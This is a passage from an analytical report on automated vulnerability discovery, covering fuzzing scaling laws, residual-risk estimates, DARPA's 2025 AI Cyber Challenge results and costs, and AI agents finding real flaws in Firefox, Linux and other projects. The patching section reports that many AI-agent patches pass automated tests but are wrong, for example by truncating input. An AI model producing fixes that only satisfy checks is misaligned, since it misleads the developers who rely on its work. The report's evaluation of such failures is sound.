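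Böhme and Falk simulated this with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs, setting each bug's rarity at random across a range of 32 doublings. With one bug, the chance of finding it rose steeply and then levelled off. With 1,000, the number found rose in a straight line, but each doubling of the machines found about 31 more bugs (1,000 divided by 32), rather than one. The law describes the shape of the curve, and its slope depends on how many bugs the software contains at each level of rarity. Doubling the machines may therefore be well worth the money across a thousand projects together, even though it would add almost nothing for any one of them.

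The law also requires bugs to vary widely in rarity, so it fails if all the bugs are equally likely to turn up or if only one is left. The mathematics covers only fuzzers that do not learn from earlier inputs. LibFuzzer and AFL do learn, which changes p as the search proceeds, so only the measurements support the law for them.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A fuzzer that has found nothing for a week may have nearly exhausted what it can reach, or it may be about to find something. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to distinguish these cases. Ecologists estimate how many species a forest contains from the animals they have caught so far. Each fuzzing input corresponds to an animal, and the path it takes through the program, or the error it triggers, corresponds to its species.

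The estimate depends on the species that have turned up exactly once:

U = f1 / n

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance U that the next input will show a new species as f1/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f1 is the number of species seen once. An input in the sample would have been new compared with all the others only if its species appears nowhere else. That is true of f1 of the n inputs, and the next input is in much the same position.

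If a fuzzer has run the badge program on 100 million inputs and 80 paths have each turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 80 in 100 million, or one in 1.25 million. At the Trail of Bits fuzzer's rate of a million runs an hour, that is a new path every 75 minutes. Most new paths contain no bug, so the chance of finding a bug is lower. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, provided that no earlier input has exposed one.

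Böhme checked the method by running AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL is designed to favour some inputs over others.

The estimates are often too high. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tested the formula on invented populations where the answer was known. With 20 bugs and 100 encounters, all 20 had appeared in about 89% of samples, so almost nothing remained to be found, yet the formula gave an average chance of 0.6% of finding a new bug. It cannot distinguish a common bug that happened to appear once from a rare one.

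In real programs the error can be much larger, because a single input runs many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's alternative counts the inputs that run at least one such piece. Three of the hundred inputs do, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the alternative's typical error was one-fifth as large. A tester who used it to decide when to stop would waste about one-seventh as much time.

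For fuzzers that learn as they run, the error can be in the other direction. Shirai and colleagues cite a study by Böhme and others in which existing methods greatly underestimated the remaining risk of such a search. The formula assumes a fixed chance of hitting a bug, but that chance changes during the search.

These estimates cover only the bugs that one combination of fuzzer, harness and sanitizer can detect. Bugs in code that no harness calls never appear in the sample. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and that no general method can decide exactly which code is reachable. A low estimate is therefore a reason to change the search, because the software may still contain bugs that the current combination cannot detect.

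### What years of fuzzing missed

GStreamer is a media library that Ubuntu uses to play videos and generate thumbnails. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes the missed bugs to low coverage. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. Running GStreamer's harnesses on more machines would have searched the same fifth of its code again. The researcher instead used a custom generator to build a new set of test files from scratch, according to GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets*.

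Better coverage figures can be misleading too. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had 16 harnesses and coverage of about 60%, which GitHub considers above average. But the document viewer that uses Poppler also loads a library for an older document format, which the OSS-Fuzz build left out. That library contained a critical vulnerability that an attacker could exploit if the victim opened a single file. In Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, vulnerabilities survived more than three years of fuzzing. The GitHub researcher blames a common habit of testing the code that reads media files and neglecting the code that writes them. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so they aren't being fuzzed even though their developers assume that Google is protecting them.

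Even with full coverage, fuzzers would miss some bugs. In a small demonstration in the GitHub account, a fuzzer ran a faulty function 1,910 times without failure, because the function fails only when one number is exactly 4,312. Other flaws lie outside the limits that fuzzers set to stay fast. AFL rejects inputs larger than about a megabyte, but one known flaw in libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Fuzzers typically allow each input between 1 and 10 milliseconds, but a flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger. In terms of Böhme and Falk's model, p is zero for such bugs under those limits, so adding machines would not help find them.

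### Harnesses written by AI

Reaching new code usually requires a new harness, which used to be written by a person who understood the project. In August 2023 Google began using a language model to write harnesses. The model drafts a harness from the function to be tested and the code that calls it. If the draft does not compile, the model revises it using the error messages. It then runs the harness briefly and fixes mistakes that cause an instant crash. After a longer run, it classifies each crash as coming from the project or from the harness. By November 2024 these steps ran automatically, though Google still wanted people to review the results before reporting them, and the model did not yet write patches.

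By then the AI-written harnesses had increased coverage in 272 projects, up from 160 in January 2024, and had reached more than 370,000 previously uncovered lines of code. In one project they raised coverage from 77 lines to 5,434. They exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines. Google thought its unreviewed results probably contained more.

The 26 vulnerabilities are few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by that date, but they were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Böhme and Falk's law implies that extra machine time finds very few new bugs after that much fuzzing. One of the 26 was in OpenSSL, where it had probably been for two decades, and Google believes that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Another was in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written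 harness already tested. The new harness did not need to reach new lines to find it, because the same lines can behave differently under different settings. Line coverage does not measure that difference.

Repairing old harnesses can have a similar effect. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them found by auditing harnesses that OSS-Fuzz already used. Repairing a broken harness exposed one of them, a low-severity bug that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years.

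Changing the search method can also make a rare bug common. For example, matching the badge number 42 one byte at a time shortens the search by a factor of roughly four million, as much as doubling the number of machines 22 times. When Böhme and Falk circulated their results, the practitioner Cornelius Aschermann objected that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, because better ways of generating inputs can reduce it by orders of magnitude. He is right, so the law applies only to a fixed method and a fixed target. Within those limits, adding machines brings slow and fairly predictable progress. Most of the large gains come from changes of method, such as agents that read source code, and these cannot be predicted from a curve fitted to machine time.

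### How fast new bugs replace old ones

The target also changes because programmers keep adding code. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs within hours of their introduction. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and others that traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent code changes. These new bugs would explain why the share of successful sessions settles at about 2% instead of falling to zero.

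The coverage data fit this account. Coverage had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28% of them. It had stayed the same in 61% of the sessions that found nothing. Shirai and colleagues attribute the falls to large additions of code that the fuzzer's inputs did not yet reach. In the encryption library mbedtls, the program grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports while the number of lines the fuzzer executed barely changed, so the covered share shrank year after year.

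In a simple model, a more powerful fuzzer finds more bugs each month only while it clears the backlog. Suppose programmers introduce 10 detectable bugs a month and the fuzzer finds 5% of the remaining stock each month. The stock settles at 200, where the fuzzer finds 10 bugs a month, as many as the programmers add. If the fuzzer's power doubles, so that it finds 10% of the stock each month, it finds 20 bugs in the first month. But the stock then shrinks towards 100, and the monthly finds fall back to 10. In the long run, the number of finds depends on how fast programmers introduce bugs.

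Some real bugs are much harder to find than others, whereas this model assumes they are all equally easy. Some last only hours, while the two OpenSSL flaws lasted 20 and 25 years in some of the most thoroughly tested open-source code. The 77% figure covers only bugs that fuzzers found, so it can't be used to estimate how many old bugs remain that fuzzers can't find.

Security researchers disagree about the size of that remainder. Dan Geer has argued that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the market in them. Bruce Schneier considers them plentiful but thinks that removing the easy ones makes software much safer. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is essentially unlimited. Spring's main argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which implies that no procedure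 can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as being free of vulnerabilities. Spring adds that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, and policies differ between organisations and change over time. For example, one company may want a server to answer queries from anyone on the internet, while another would consider that a security hole.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than Spring draws from it. It rules out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program may have few flaws or none, and people have proved some small programs correct. The point about policies is stronger, but it matters little for memory errors, which almost everyone counts as faults and which make up much of what fuzzers find. The better evidence against early depletion is empirical. GStreamer yielded 29 vulnerabilities after seven years of fuzzing,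 and OpenSSL was still yielding flaws older than OSS-Fuzz.

Neither argument gives a rate. A new method's first search of old software draws on a backlog of bugs that may have built up over decades, so its total will overstate what the method can find in later years. Repeating the search with the same system some months later would separate the backlog from the flow of new bugs.

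## The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA started a second contest for fully automatic systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. This time the teams could use large language models, and the targets were real open-source projects instead of programs written for the contest. In the August 2025 final, seven systems spent about 143 hours searching for flaws, proving them and patching them without human help.

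The fullest account is *SoK*, a joint study by the organisers and members of the finalist teams, who analysed the contest database and the code of all seven systems. Taesoo Kim led the winning team and directed the study. The study's counts come from the official records, but its explanations of why a system failed rely partly on reports from that system's builders.

### Projects, budgets and systems

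A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 entrants to seven. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic patching, notes that the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

The organisers prepared 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, which ranged from a library of 16,000 lines to Wireshark, with 4.9 million. In 16 challenges the systems had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 they received a proposed change and had to look for flaws in it. Those 32 searches were much narrower, since the changes with synthetic flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long.

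The challenges contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers based most of them on historical flaws but wrote them by hand so that no model could have read about them during training. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges. Some were less realistic, including three backdoors in the style of a capture-the-flag contest, labelled with the word "flag". A system could fix these backdoors by deleting them.

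Every scored project came with harnesses in the OSS-Fuzz format, 301 in all. The systems therefore never had to write one to score.

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel and used language models to write patches. Six also used models to produce starting inputs for the fuzzers, and in five an AI agent read the code and tried to construct a proof directly. The designs otherwise had little in common. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, combined eight patching agents. A small team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain used 23 simple strategies, each in its own script, and had AI write more than 90% of its code.

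### How the teams scored

A proof of vulnerability was worth 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6. The proof only had to make the program fail in a way the organisers could detect, such as a crash. Systems also judged 13 reports of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, eight genuine and five false, for 0.5 to 1 point each. A system could also group the proof, patch and report that belonged to the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if the grouping was correct and losing up to 7 if it was wrong. The organisers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each result would save or waste.

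A proof or patch submitted immediately earned full points, and one submitted at the deadline earned half. Wrong submissions reduced a system's total for that challenge. If half its submissions were wrong, it lost 6%, and if 60% were wrong, it lost 13%. Both figures fit the formula

penalty = w^4

where w is the share of submissions that were wrong. At 10% wrong, the formula gives a loss of 0.01%. A few mistakes therefore cost almost nothing, while a flood of guesses was expensive.

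Of Team Atlanta's 392.8 points, 171.0 came from patches, 136.2 from grouping and only 79.6 from proofs. Forecasts of flaw-finding should therefore use the counts of flaws rather than the scores.

### Fifty-four of 70, or of 63

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, the contest's manager at DARPA, first reported that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 synthetic flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers then reviewed their list and concluded that it held 63 flaws. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the rates to 86% and 68% for the same 54 finds and 43 patches. The old total of 70 flaws also appears in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from that September.

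In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 synthetic flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). In the final, they found 54 of 63 and patched 43 (68%). DARPA mistakenly describes that 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified", when it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 68% of the flaws they found in the semifinal (15 of 22) and 80% in the final (43 of 54). The share of all flaws patched rose much more, from 25% to 68%, mostly because the systems found more flaws to patch.

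All these totals combine the work of several systems, none of which found all 54 flaws alone. Team Atlanta had the most correct proofs, 43 after removing duplicates. Its system, Atlantis, found at most 68% of the flaws on the organisers' list, and fewer if any of those proofs were for unlisted flaws.

### Reliability and the ranking

The table uses *SoK*'s data on scores, spending and accuracy. "Correct" means correct out of all submissions that counted, leaving out duplicates.

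| Team | Score | Spending | Correct proofs | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
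| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, proved nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. Lacrosse's system sent in more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before its main computer ran out of memory early in the contest and never recovered.

Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace with Team Atlanta at first, then almost stopped scoring about halfway through. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files filled about a terabyte of disk. Theori also lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have come second with fewer wrong submissions. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also failed without warning on every challenge from one Java project. Its lead came mostly from the later phases, when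 several rivals had stopped or slowed.

*SoK* concludes that stability explains most of the gap in scores, and that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. Theori's and Lacrosse's results set a lower limit on what their methods could do, and the methods may have been much better. In DARPA's podcast, Carney similarly calls the scoreboard an accurate record of the contest but not of the teams' potential.

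As in 2016, the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. But idle systems no longer earned any points, as they had in 2016 for leaving their programs alone.

### What ordinary fuzzing could find

*SoK* ran a baseline of plain parallel fuzzing on the same flaws to measure how much the newer techniques added. In each of three runs, it fuzzed every harness that led to a flaw for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. It counted a flaw as found if any of the runs found it.

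The baseline found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often have to follow strict formats, many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing, and the starting inputs supplied for Java projects were worse.

The figure for C is also high because of how the organisers designed the contest. Their notes show that they made most flaws in three C projects easy to find, to test whether systems could patch the flaws and tell them apart. Those three projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, so the 75% doesn't show how well fuzzing works on C code in general.

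The contest systems proved 22 flaws that the baseline missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Since they found 54 in total, they must have missed two that the baseline found, and the systems and the baseline both missed another seven.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges built around a change to the code. The change showed systems where to look, which evidently helped language models more than it helped fuzzers. Two teams used directed fuzzing, which steers inputs towards a chosen piece of code, but they found no flaw in these challenges that the other teams had missed.

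Finding other flaws depended on working out what the program does to its input. If the badge program compressed or encoded the badge number before checking it, a fuzzer could not find 42 one byte at a time, because a nearly correct guess would look no better than a wrong one. A model can read the code, identify the encoding and write a short script that produces the right input. But when an input had to pass through several cryptographic steps, the models' small errors accumulated, and two such flaws in C went unfound.

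The baseline is only approximate. It had the advantage of knowing which harnesses mattered, while the contest systems had to divide their machines among all of them, but longer runs or better starting inputs might have found more. The researchers credit language models with most of the 22 extra finds because models were the main addition to fuzzing that most teams shared. This inference is reasonable but weaker than a controlled test, since the researchers did not switch off individual parts of each system to measure what they contributed.

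42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis to find flaws, and used models mainly to write starting inputs. It spent only $1,100 on models in the final and made 41 correct proofs of vulnerability, while Team Atlanta spent $29,400 on models and made 43. On this set of flaws, a good fuzzing system with a little help from models could find nearly as much as the most elaborate entrant.

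### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The contest automatically checked whether a patched program still compiled, whether the proof still made it fail, and whether it still passed the project's own tests. *PatchIsland* notes that the organisers also reviewed patches by hand after the contest.

*SoK* found that human review changed which of two AI agents did better at patching the 63 flaws. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and a minimal program that searches the code and proposes a fix. Each received the proof and crash report for every flaw and attempted a patch in three separate runs. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two experts judged 20 of these wrong (38%). The minimal agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts judged 26 wrong (46%). That left Claude Code slightly ahead, with 33 correct patches to 31.

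The badge program, which overflows when a name is longer than 20 characters, can illustrate most of the mistakes. One bad patch stops printing when a name is too long, which prevents the crash but leaves that person without a badge. Another checks the length on the visitors' form but not on the staff form, which has the same flaw. A third cuts names off at 20 characters, and the tests pass because none of them uses a long name. The real errors also included patches that introduced new bugs and patches that failed because the agent did not understand a communication standard the project followed.

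The better contest systems made fewer such errors. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits's were wrong. All 11 of Shellphish's were right, possibly because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting and held back doubtful patches. These rates cover only the patches the teams chose to submit, so caution rather than skill may explain part of the difference. Seven Java flaws were not patched by any contest system or baseline agent.

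Later tests found the same gap. *PatchBench* reports that checking only whether the original proof still works overstates the number of correct patches by a factor of 1.83. Atlantis stopped the proof in 92.0% of that benchmark's tasks but solved only 48.4%. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six real flaws and found a low rate of complete fixes. They chose complex, serious flaws and in some tests gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. Their result therefore shows how patching fails in hard cases and does not give a typical rate.

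Human review also adds to the cost of automatic patching. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model usage, and checking them took one person a week. A forecast of that cost has to include the reviewer's time, unless a better automatic check can replace the review.

### What a finding cost

Carney puts total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and the cost per successful task at about $152. DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a "task" in this figure is not a flaw.

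Carney's slides define a task success as a proof, a patch, a report verdict or a correct grouping. One system could therefore score several successes on a single flaw, and seven systems could score seven times as many. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but the accuracy figures in *SoK* imply only about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, or roughly $835 each. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates. If so, Lacrosse, which was malfunctioning, could account for half of all the successes with its 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, and those duplicates would have lowered the average cost per success.

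Dividing the same $359,000 by the 54 distinct synthetic flaws gives about $6,650 per flaw, 44 times the advertised price. This overestimates what one buyer would pay, because the total covers seven systems that mostly found the same flaws. Total spending per correct proof was about $2,400 at Team Atlanta, $970 at 42-b3yond-6ug and $935 at Theori, and that money also paid for patches and everything else the systems did.

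These prices exclude the two years the teams spent building their systems and the organisers' work supplying harnesses and confirming results. The organisers also made sure that most challenges contained a vulnerability. A search of ordinary software would spend much of its budget on code where it finds nothing.

### Real flaws during and after the contest

Because the projects were real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java. It said that the affected project's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams supplied patches for 11, all in Java according to Carney, whose slides marked the list as provisional while disclosure to maintainers continued. *SoK* later raised the total to 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

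The real flaws found are better evidence of practical use than the synthetic ones, because nobody planted them to be found. But nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained, so we can't calculate a success rate. The organisers had also added some of the projects to OSS-Fuzz for the contest, and the first search of a project usually turns up a backlog of flaws.

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, up to $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. This matches the limit per project, so the 83 may be a count of awards instead of separate flaws.

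The follow-up differed from the final because people chose the projects and dealt with the maintainers, and the teams changed their systems to accept more kinds of software and write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to analyse medical devices. The 83 finds show that the technology was useful outside the contest, but they don't measure what an unattended system can do, or at what cost.

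Moving the original systems into ordinary use proved difficult. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes all seven as closely tied to the contest's infrastructure and to particular cloud services. Its researchers separated Atlantis from that infrastructure, and the system then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

### 2016 and 2025 compared

The two finals look like two points on one curve, but they differed in almost everything that affects a success rate.

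| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the software | compiled programs | source code, with harnesses |
| Origin of the software | small services written for the contest | real C and Java projects |
| Standard of proof | control of the processor or a leaked secret | a crash or other detectable failure |
| Duration | about 9 hours | about 143 hours |
| Result | 20 of 82 challenges (24%) | 54 of 63 synthetic flaws (86%) |

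Some of these differences made the 2025 competition harder, because real projects are far larger than the 2016 programs and do many more things that an automatic tool can mishandle. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, calls the 2016 platform "a contrived computer architecture". The 2025 competition was easier in other ways, because the systems could read the source code and had about 16 times as long.

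The standard of proof may matter most, since Shellphish's machine in 2016 could exploit fewer than half of the programs in which it found promising crashes. The 2025 contest did not call for exploits, so its results cannot show whether machines had become better at producing them. Its standard was closest to that of the 2015 qualifier, where a crash was enough and entrants crashed about 70% of the programs.

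To see how little the contests reveal about growth, suppose a forecaster ignores all this and calculates a doubling time anyway. If a share rises from s1 to s2 over a time t, then

d = t / log2(s2 / s1)

The share rose from 24% in the 2016 final to 86% in the 2025 final, 108 months later, which gives a doubling time of about five years. With the same endpoint, the doubling time is about 35 years when measured from the 2015 qualifier's 70% and ten months when measured from the 2024 semifinal's 37%, a difference of more than 40-fold. None of these doubling times could support a forecast, because a share of 86% cannot double again.

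Estimating a growth rate would require comparing the 2016 and 2025 systems on the same test. Researchers could run the 2025 systems on the 2016 programs under the 2016 standard of proof, or run the 2016 machines' methods on compiled versions of the 2025 projects. Even then, two data points could not show whether progress had been steady or had come mostly after language models could read code.

### From the semifinal to the final

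*ATLANTIS* describes the formats of the two events as substantially different, and most of the changes helped the systems. The rise from 37% to 86% in one year still looks like a fairer comparison, since both events used source code and the same general task.

DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems in the semifinal on challenges from five projects: the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The final used 24 projects, all new except Tika, and a new set of flaws. The organisers also removed two obstacles. Teams no longer had to prove a flaw with their own system to earn points for patching it, because the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. The projects also came in the standard OSS-Fuzz format, so systems could run on them without the project-specific engineering that the semifinal had required.

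The finalists had an extra year to work on their systems, three unscored practice rounds and control of their own cloud computers. AI companies increased their donations of model credits at least tenfold per team. The models had also improved. Carney lists Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini among those the finalists used most, and all three came out after the semifinal.

The change shows that, with a year's work, more money and newer models, a few teams could build systems that found most of the synthetic flaws in large real projects. These systems could also patch quickly, as the average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The change does not show how much of the improvement came from better models, better engineering, bigger budgets or easier flaws. Those causes could behave very differently in future, because models may continue to improve at a similar pace, but a move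 to a more convenient format cannot be repeated every year.

Some evidence suggests that the model matters most for patching. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) retested the final's 63 crashes with ten combinations of general-purpose agents and newer models. *PatchBench* cites this work as showing that such agents now patch these flaws well, and that the choice of model matters more than the software around it. In *PatchBench*'s own tests, the contest systems did worse than general-purpose agents running the same model. It attributes part of Atlantis's shortfall to step-by-step procedures designed for weaker models, which used up the budget and kept a stronger model from exploring the code freely.

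## AI agents on real software, 2024 to 2026

In DARPA's contests, the organisers chose the programs and made sure most contained a flaw. Companies and individual researchers have also used language models to search ordinary software, where nobody knows in advance which flaws exist. These searches come closer to what a forecaster wants to predict, but they are hard to compare because each searcher chose the target, the budget and which results to publish.

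### The first finds

In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. Two of its teams, Project Zero and DeepMind, had narrowed the search by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related flaws that the developers might have missed. The agent confirmed the flaw by running the program and making it crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the affected code appeared in an official release. Google did not report how much the search cost.

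The Google team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. OSS-Fuzz could not have found it either, because its build of SQLite left out the faulty part. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer made for that target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

By August 2025 Google had announced 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, mostly in open-source software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick. The agent found and reproduced each one by itself, and a human expert checked each report before Google sent it. Google did not publish how much searching the agent did or how often it failed, so extra machine time could explain the whole increase from one flaw to 20 in nine months.

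Heelan, a researcher working alone, published failures as well as successes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan tested OpenAI's model o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no agent framework or tools, only selected code containing a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. In 100 runs, o3 reported that flaw eight times and reported nonexistent flaws 28 times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the known flaw three times. When Heelan supplied much more code, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but another of its reports described a real flaw that Heelan had not known about. Heelan had no automatic check and had to read the reports to separate the real flaws from the false ones.

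About a year later, Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to find several kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, including one that dated from 2003. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini: "I have never found one of these in my life before." When he repeated the search with models six to eight months older, they found only a small fraction of the same flaws. besthub.dev's *One Bash Script, One Weekend* reports that the search took one person and a weekend of computing. Checking took longer than searching, and mathewsachin (2026), a blogger, reports that Carlini had hundreds more possible flaws and no time to validate them.

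### Scores on known flaws

Benchmarks of known flaws allow fairer comparisons between models. CyberGym takes its 1,507 tasks from flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. It must write an input that makes that code fail but not the fixed version.

The CyberGym paper reported a best score of 11.9% in June 2025, and a later version that also tested OpenAI's newer model GPT-5 reported 22.0%. Anthropic later reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in April 2026, 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The share of unsolved tasks fell by about half between those two models, from 33.4% to 16.9%, though Anthropic announced them only about two months apart. CyberGym can measure little further progress because a perfect model would score only 17 points higher than Mythos Preview, and some of the remaining tasks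 may have descriptions too vague for anyone to solve.

A high score on CyberGym is also weak evidence that an agent can discover flaws, because the agent starts with a description of each one. Fuzzers had already found every flaw in the benchmark, so it leaves out the kinds that fuzzers cannot detect.

Exploitation scores still have room to rise. *ExploitGym* tests whether agents can turn known flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel into working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's specialised security model GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5%.

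### Mythos Preview and Firefox

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It formed Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from AISLE, a company that sells a competing system, summarises the main claim that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

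One of the examples was a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without exposing the flaw.

The OpenBSD search is one of the few with a published cost. Anthropic ran its agent on the code about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total. Besides the 27-year-old flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, the runs produced several dozen other findings, at a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

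Anthropic also runs each new model on roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points. It grades the worst failure the model causes on a scale from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 failures at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades and reached grade 5 on ten projects. A forecaster who tracked only crashes would have seen them slightly more than double and missed the larger change, the rise in full control from zero cases to ten.

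Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's severity ratings by reviewing 198 of the model's reports by hand. The contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one grade of it in 98%. This is good evidence about those reports, but they are a small part of the thousands that Anthropic said it had.

The work on Firefox had a stronger outside check because Mozilla, the browser's maker, decided what counted as a vulnerability. Opus 4.6 first examined nearly 6,000 source files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla counted 22 of the findings as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity. Most of the others were ordinary bugs. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

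The total rose twelvefold from one model to the next, but the second search also had more people and better tools for sorting the results. Neither company published the cost of the whole search, so outsiders can't work out how much of the increase came from the model.

Bot Mutiny reports that in November 2026 GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought. Mozilla had already fixed 180 other high-severity flaws in the browser in April. Some of the 81 may have been in code added after that, and Mythos Preview had missed the rest.

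AISLE disputes how much of this success is due to the model. It gave smaller, cheaper models code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight detected one of the main examples, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE concludes that the system that chooses code and checks results matters more than access to the best model. But AISLE had already selected the faulty code, which removed most of the search. A model that detects a flaw in a short passage may still fail to find it among millions of lines, or may report just as many flaws in passages that have none.

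### The Linux kernel run

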